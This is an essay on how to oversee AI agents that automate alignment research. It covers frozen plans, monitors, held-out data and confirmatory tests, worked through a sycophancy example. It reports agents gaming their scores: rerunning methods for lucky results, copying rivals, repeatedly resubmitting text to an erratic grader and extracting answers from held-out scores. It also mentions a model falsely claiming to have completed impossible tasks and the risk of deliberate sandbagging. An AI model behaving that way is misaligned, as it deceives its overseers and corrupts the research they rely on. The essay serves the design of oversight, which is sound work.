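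*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best agent method also beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts.

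A fairer comparison was between runs with different starting points. Thirty runs began with a human researcher's idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully before they could modify or abandon it, and thirty others began with whatever the agents chose. The two groups reached similar scores. On problems like these, having a person choose what the agent tries first may add little, at least if the agent is free to change course afterwards.

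#### Whether a prescribed workflow helps

Neither study properly tested whether agents do better with a fixed workflow. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a sequence in which agents proposed ideas, wrote a plan and code, ran a small test, trained the model in full and analysed the results. Agents did worse with this sequence than with no workflow. When they chose their own steps, they would first run a small experiment to check a doubtful assumption, whereas the fixed sequence made them start full training too soon. Agents also did much worse when given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. But Wen and colleagues give no figures and say they have not validated these patterns at full scale. The main experiments in the August study compared starting ideas, not workflows.

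A written plan can also avoid a badly chosen sequence of steps, for example by calling for a small test first. The August study used something close to a plan for every attempt. Before training, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" that described the method, the data and the settings, but no results. The software froze this document, and a second AI compared it with the code. If the code did something materially different, the agent could not proceed, and any later edit to the code required a new approval. The agents could therefore choose each method, but could not reinterpret it after seeing the score.

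Chen, Wen and Kirchner's monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had only rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The frozen mini-papers don't fully explain the low rate, since the agents also had no access to the test questions and knew that a monitor would read their code.

### Agents that pursue the score instead of the question

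Arcadia Impact, an AI safety group, had more mixed results in three runs it described in August 2026. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours.

One task was to teach a model sets of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But the team had been copying the agents' conversations partway through and asking the copies what their goals were. The answers revealed problems that the researcher had missed, though none of them ruined the result. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had worked directly on the score meant for the final evaluation instead of the practice score. A third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates because it expected one of them to score well by chance.

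In another run, the agents had to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests and used these to find a method that worked. A repeat of the run went similarly. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three, and thinks the agents did well because they could no longer try to raise their score.

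The remaining task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have spread among AI safety researchers. Language models graded the drafts erratically, giving the same content 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents noticed this and kept resubmitting the same text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team told the agents to try new things, altered the scoring and offered them a human draft to build on, but the agents went back to resubmitting each time. The team's messages conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, which the agents continued to follow.

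Arcadia Impact warns that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the gaming, because agents could have inferred from the one-sided task that misrepresentation was acceptable. It has not tested this, and the three tasks differed in too many ways to isolate any one cause. When a plan fixes the answer as well as the question, the agent's task becomes advocacy, so the sycophancy team should write "find out what in the data affects sycophancy" rather than "show that filtering reduces it".

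### What a plan for exploratory work can still fix

A team that can't specify the method can still specify its limits. For the search into the causes of sycophancy, the team might first collect 586 test questions, check that the user's claim is false in each one, and set half of them aside at random. It could then write the following rules:

| Part | Rule for the search | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
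| Scope | Remove conversations from the original 20,000. Add no data, and leave the base model and training settings alone. | Compare each training file with the original, and compare the hashes of the model and settings |
| Budget | At most 40 training runs or 200 GPU-hours | The computing cluster's list of jobs |
| Forbidden data | The 293 reserved questions, in storage that the executor can't read | The storage system's access log |
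| Record of runs | Before each run, log the filter and the reason for trying it. Afterwards, log the result, even if the run crashed. | One log entry for every job on the cluster's list |
| Switch | When the budget runs out, or earlier if one filter looks promising, stop and propose a single filter for a confirmatory test. | The date of the frozen plan, and the first access to the reserved questions |

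A reviewer can check whether the agent is following these rules without knowing what it will discover. This check shows how many filters the agent tried and which questions it never saw, but it doesn't show that the discovery is real.

The agent must also not see any scores on the reserved questions, since it could extract answers from them, as the agents in the April study did. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the cheating only at very strict limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents budgeted their attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the operating system to block the agents' access to the held-out data.

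The budget limits how many attempts the agent makes as well as what they cost. A team that knows the agent made at most 40 attempts can estimate how good the best result would look by chance alone. Without a budget, the agent could make 400 attempts, and the team would have to rely entirely on the log to know how many there were.

### Keeping a record of the search

A list of runs doesn't show why people chose them, and people give unreliable accounts of decisions they made while working with an AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but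 only 15% mentioned the agent.

This is a good reason to record decisions as they happen. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes keeping a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI shaped. Few researchers keep one now. The UC OSPO Network reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had rejected. In the sycophancy search, an entry might record that the agent proposed removing conversations in which users mention their credentials, that a researcher preferred a filter for flattery, and that both had seen the results of the first 16 runs.

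#### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent record its hypotheses in a fixed form. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction to test and its own estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change the estimate only by attaching evidence and giving a reason. The software does not let the agent mark a hypothesis as supported if the estimate is below 0.8, or as refuted if it is above 0.2. The agent can also shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, if it says why. A chain of hashes protects the log, as in *prereg*.

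The researchers tested the system on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. In one run, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them. In a run on a different family of materials, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, which fell to 0.18. An ordinary write-up might omit both failures, although they redirected the rest of the search.

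Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that used the same language model and ordinary planning tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. The comparison is partly circular, because the planning agent had no tool for recording beliefs, and it covers only three runs of each agent. It also doesn't show that the protocol leads to more accurate conclusions.

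The probabilities are the agent's opinions, and the agent also decides whether its evidence is good enough to count. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them hard enough. They suggest that a program or an independent agent could check the evidence in future. Less capable models also used the system badly. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

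#### Brain Researcher

Brain Researcher, a system for brain-imaging studies described in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), goes further and tests promising findings under frozen plans. A researcher first decides which datasets and types of analysis the agent may use, and how many evaluations it may run. Before each analysis, a "commitment card" freezes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure. Afterwards, a "claim card" records the conclusion and gives it one of six labels, such as accepted, qualified or rejected. Early results can lead to a new question, but it must be tested in a separate analysis with its own frozen plan.

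In one project, the agent evaluated 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive scores from brain scans, and the best correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.487. The researcher then froze a related method and evaluated it ten times on the same group of people. Its median correlation was 0.332, compared with 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method. The 0.487 and the 0.332 come from somewhat different methods and evaluations, but a drop is normal when researchers pick the best of many attempts and then test it more strictly. Testing on different people might lower the correlation further.

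Another project tested a prediction on new data. The agent examined an AI model that predicts how the brain responds to sounds, looking for changes in how the model represents categories such as voices and tools. The largest change varied too much between sound collections, so the agent suggested studying speech and tools instead. A researcher approved the idea and froze the prediction that the model would separate speech from tools less clearly in its later layers. The prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons on three new sets of 48 sounds. Three of four unused collections showed the same pattern, but that result was not statistically significant.

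The system's automated review has also failed. In a study of schizophrenia, it missed that an agent had counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, including results in the wrong direction. A person found the error by inspecting the code and outputs, and Chen, Lu and colleagues then added a check for direction. In a later trial, the review accepted none of 16 invalid claims, although with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as 19%.

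### From exploration to a frozen test of sycophancy

Suppose the agent in the sycophancy search tries 40 filters, with one training run each, and none of them has any effect. The true rate of sycophancy is 30% with every filter, but random variation gives the measured rates a standard deviation of four points. On average, the lowest of the 40 measured rates will be about 2.16 standard deviations below the true rate, so the best filter will seem to reduce sycophancy by about 8.6 points. This apparent reduction would be due to chance even if the agent reported it accurately and kept a complete log.

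Retraining with new seeds would remove some of that luck. It would not help if the filter happened to suit the 293 questions the agent used for the search. The confirmatory test therefore needs both new seeds and the reserved questions.

Now suppose the best filter removes conversations in which the assistant abandons a correct answer after the user objects, and that the rate fell from 30% to 19% in the search. The team would proceed as follows:

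1. The agent stops exploring and hands over the filter's code and the log of all 40 runs.
2. A person writes a confirmatory plan for this one filter. The baseline again removes the same number of conversations at random, and the decision rule is the one from the original experiment.
3. The team chooses the number of runs. The 11-point drop is probably an overestimate, so the team plans for a drop of six points. With a standard deviation of four points, it needs about eight runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that.
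4. The team freezes the plan. The executor trains 16 models with new seeds, and only then do the models answer the reserved questions.
5. The report gives both results and labels the first as the best of 40 exploratory attempts.

Suppose the drop in the confirmatory test is 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 10.6. The interval lies above zero and extends past five points, so the verdict favors the filter. If the filter had no effect, the test would return this verdict about 2.5% of the time, however many filters the agent had tried beforehand. Taking three filters into confirmatory testing would raise the chance of at least one false success to as much as 7.3%, and the plan would need a stricter threshold for each.

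The agent that found the filter doesn't need to do the final calculation. In *CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for brain-imaging research, an agent translates a question into a machine-readable plan, which the software then locks. Ordinary scripts fit the statistical models, and the agent only drafts the summary. The software discards any number in the draft that differs from the scripts' output.

The reserved questions can be used for only one test. If the test fails and the agent resumes its search knowing the result, the team needs a new set for the next test. Writing more questions takes fairly little work, but a brain-imaging group might have to recruit more patients.

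How different the new data should be depends on the claim. The reserved questions can support a claim about this model and questions of this type. For a claim about chatbots in general, the team would need other models, perhaps including one that a developer hasn't released yet. In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a held-out benchmark to choose between the leading methods, then used an automated audit that had played no part in the choice as the final test. In a side experiment, they had agents look for more unusual methods. The unusual method for sycophancy scored at least as well as the ordinary one on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but did worse in the audit.

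The confirmatory test takes 80 GPU-hours at five per run, on top of 200 for the search. That is too much compute to use on every filter, so most of the 40 will never get one. The log shouldn't list them as failures, because even a filter that lowers sycophancy by six points would show a drop of less than two points in about one run in six.

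## What a passed check does not show

A filter can pass a confirmatory test in which the executor kept every commitment and still not make the chatbot less sycophantic with its users. The argument from "the work followed the plan" to "the conclusion can be trusted" has five premises:

1. The executor followed the plan.
2. The plan settled every choice that could have changed the conclusion.
3. The experiment in the plan bears on the question.
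4. The people who approved the plan understood it.
5. Whoever uses the result weighs it correctly with the rest of the evidence.

Checking the work against the plan supports only the first premise, and imperfectly, since checkers miss some deviations. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the other four premises, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. People's understanding of the plan matters for a different reason than the other premises do. Without it, nobody would have a good reason to think the plan was sound, even if it was.

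### Choices that nobody wrote down

A checker can compare the work only with what the plan specifies. The plan for the original sycophancy experiment doesn't set a maximum length for the chatbot's answers. Suppose the executor caps them at 60 words to save time. The baseline models tend to open politely and correct the user a few sentences later, so the cap often cuts off the correction. The filtered models correct the user at once. The judge then labels many baseline answers as agreement, so the filter seems to work, even though both sets of models would have corrected the user equally often without the cap.

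The checker could go through the executor's code and list every setting that the plan doesn't mention. Most will be harmless, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which could matter.

### Test questions unlike real conversations

Now suppose the plan has no such gap and the executor follows it exactly. The rate of sycophancy falls from 30% to 20%, and the verdict favours the filter. But every test question is a single message, such as a request to confirm that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. People who want a chatbot to take their side seldom talk like that. For example, they describe a quarrel with a sister, object to the chatbot's balanced answer, and add details that make her look worse.

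Suppose that, of 1,000 real conversations in which the user would welcome undeserved agreement, 100 resemble the test questions and 900 resemble the quarrel. The filter lowers the number of sycophantic conversations from 30 to 20 among the 100 and leaves it at 225 among the 900. The overall rate falls by one percentage point, from 25.5% to 24.5%, compared with ten points in the test.

These numbers are invented, but the mismatch is realistic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to check about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. A one-message test contains no pushback. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had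 a simulated user press eight models over five messages, and 94% of the sycophantic or unsympathetic passages that their automated judge cited came after the first reply. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the share in ordinary use may well be lower.

Longer conversations would improve the test, but the team would still have to decide which kind of sycophancy to measure. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a method for rating chatbots, divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three existing tests to open models at successive stages of training. One of the models, Tülu 3, first learned from example conversations and then went through two further stages of training, which changed its scores as follows:

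| What counts as sycophantic | Before the later stages | After them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 50.9% | 45.7% | −5.2 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 84.8% | 93.5% | +8.7 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 74.5% | 74.0% | −0.5 |

Three teams could each preregister a different one of these tests and follow their plans exactly, and one could conclude that the later training reduces sycophancy, another that it increases sycophancy, and the third that it makes no difference. Each row compares two versions of a single model, so chance may explain part of the changes.

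Using an established benchmark doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Whether a language model had graded the answers predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept did. The paper notes that concepts like these may have several sides, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Still, a verdict from one benchmark may not hold on another.

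A test can also miss a harmful side effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But its rate of failing to respond properly to what the user had shared, for instance by ignoring their distress, rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. If the plan had measured only sycophancy, the result would have looked like a clear success.

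A written plan helps a little with all of this because it puts the claim next to the measure. The claim in the sycophancy plan is about "sycophantic answers", while the measure counts agreement with false statements in a single message. A reader who notices the difference before the experiment can narrow the claim or add longer conversations about personal matters. Nobody will notice it by confirming afterwards that the executor used the right 293 questions. (An experiment can also be too small to bear on the question, like the reproductions that made a good method look worse than a simpler one.)

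### Errors that reviewers are unlikely to notice

The sycophancy team can at least compare its test with how the chatbot behaves in real conversations. For some of the most important questions in alignment research, nobody can safely make such a comparison. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that automated research could therefore convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the agents intends to deceive anyone.

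Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company where each generation of agents helps to assess the safety of the next. The assessment is an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden objective. They observe that tasks which look clear-cut contain many judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. They worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

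To observe directly whether an advanced AI would do serious harm, researchers would have to put it in a situation where it could do so. Instead, they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models they have trained to misbehave, and signals inside the network. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system.

Finally, someone has to combine the evidence from separate papers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong too. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even if each paper's estimate of its own uncertainty is correct.

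An invented calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Each of ten studies would miss a scheming model 30% of the time and would never accuse an innocent one, and all ten find nothing. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. The probability that this model is scheming drops to about 1 in 680,000. Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case none of the studies could detect scheming. Then:

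P(scheming | ten clean results) ≈ (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Another hundred studies based on the same theory would leave the figure at 2.4%, however faithfully their executors followed the plans.

Human researchers make errors of all these kinds too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI work. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model also share blind spots, agents produce more work to review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but an overconfident safety assessment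 could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

All of this is a prediction, since Bowkis and colleagues don't compare error rates in human and automated alignment research. Some of the evidence they cite concerns errors that a run record would expose, such as GPT-5.5 claiming in 29% of samples that it had completed an impossible coding task. Their claim about errors that reviewers miss is harder to test, though they suggest a test in which one team hides errors in a set of papers and another tries to find them.

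People can misjudge mixed evidence even when no agents are involved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the usual tests had given good results and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests had tracked sycophancy. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem when combined. Additional, carefully planned experiments would have helped only if one of them had tested the combined model for sycophancy.

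A written plan reduces some of these problems more than others:

| Problem | What a plan improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement calls in clear-cut tasks | People make the main ones in the open, before there are results | Poor calls, and calls that nobody foresaw |
| Stand-in measures | Readers can compare the measure with the claim | Doubt about whether the stand-in predicts what the real system will do |
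| Errors shared across studies | Readers can see which studies rely on the same assumptions, if the plans list them | The shared errors, which a common template may even spread |
| Errors that reviewers tend to miss | The executor has fewer choices in which to make them | Errors in the plan itself |
| Too much work to review | Reviewers can begin with a few pages per study | The job of combining the results |

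A company could also write a plan for the whole safety assessment, listing the studies that will count, the assumptions they share, and the findings that would stop a release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when other metrics look good. Such a rule doesn't remove shared errors, but it makes an inconvenient doubt harder to dismiss once the other results are in.

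### Reasons to expect people to judge the work well

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful, at least about experiments. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research has a number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. Normal science, such as biology or physics, often has no such number, but experiments and mathematics constrain its ideas, and scientists have a fairly good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

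In Carlsmith's view, much alignment research is normal science. In one of the essay's examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and the models became misaligned more broadly. Readers can judge this kind of experiment much as they would one in biology, and others can test rival explanations of the result by checking their predictions. Alignment researchers can also look inside the models they study and run experiments much faster than biologists can. A frozen plan suits this kind of work best because there is an experiment to specify.

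Carlsmith expects empirical research to improve people's judgement of conceptual research. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether an AI's help makes those people better at spotting them. Agents could run many such experiments under written plans, because the researchers would know where the mistakes were. Carlsmith separately discusses the risk that an AI deliberately does worse research than it could, which a check against the plan might not reveal.

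The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Carlsmith accepts that the case for a model's safety is partly conceptual. Someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. A reader goes further in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, arguing that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. That seems right about the overall assessment but too strong about individual experiments, because their predictions can fail regardless of anyone's judgement.

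In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, offers a different reason for hope. Leike argues that people need only build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superhuman AI themselves. Because they are experts, they will be able to understand its work. Some areas already have usable measures. In others, Leike suggests, people could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it and refine it until it is hard to cheat. They could also have agents replicate the most interesting results many times.

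Replication would expose lucky results and many coding errors, but not a bad measure. If a hundred agents ask the same 293 questions, they will all find roughly the same ten-point drop. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can give consistent scores while missing part of what they are meant to cover. Refining a rubric after seeing what agents do with it is exploratory work, so the final version needs a test on new material. Leike admits that Anthropic worked on hard tasks without clear criteria for much of 2025 and made little progress. Leike also does not expect people to keep understanding what models do once the models are well beyond human level.

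### When an AI drafts the plan

The earlier estimate of a researcher's time was 10 hours, including 4 for writing the plan. If an AI drafted the plan and the researcher approved it in half an hour, the total would fall to 6.5 hours. Many teams will be tempted to do this. The AI's draft may also be more thorough than a person's, as the agents' robustness checks were in the immigration study.

The case for checking work against a plan depends on people having decided what would count as evidence. If one model drafts the plan, carries it out and checks the result, a pass shows little more than that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. The researcher's approval is then the only outside judgement, and people tend to accept what an AI suggests, as the specialists in causal inference did with their coding agent.

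Bowkis and colleagues' argument about approval also applies to plans. If training rewards an AI for plans that people approve, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that approvers overlook. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to eventually invent their own measures, while people review the results as a funding body reviews what its grants have produced. A flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

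An AI might produce a draft for the sycophancy experiment with a correct sample-size calculation, four seeds per arm, a decision rule without gaps and 293 questions it wrote itself. A reviewer who knows statistics could confirm all of this in half an hour and sign the draft. But the reviewer would have to know how users talk, or go and find out, to notice that the questions don't sound like them.

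It therefore seems sensible for a person to write the claim, the measure and the decision rule, and for the AI to fill in the rest. If the AI drafts everything, some cheap precautions may help, though they are untested:

- Before opening the draft, the approver writes down what they would measure and which result would change their mind, then compares this with the plan.
- The approver reads 20 of the test questions next to 20 real conversations.
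- The approver describes one way in which the executor could follow the plan exactly and still reach a false conclusion.
- Colleagues occasionally plant a serious flaw in a draft to see whether the approver finds it.

Planting flaws would also let the team estimate roughly how reliable an approval is. Suppose 30% of the AI's drafts have a serious flaw, and the approver catches 60% of these and never rejects a sound draft. About 15% of the approved plans would then be seriously flawed, and an executor that followed one of them exactly would pass every later check.
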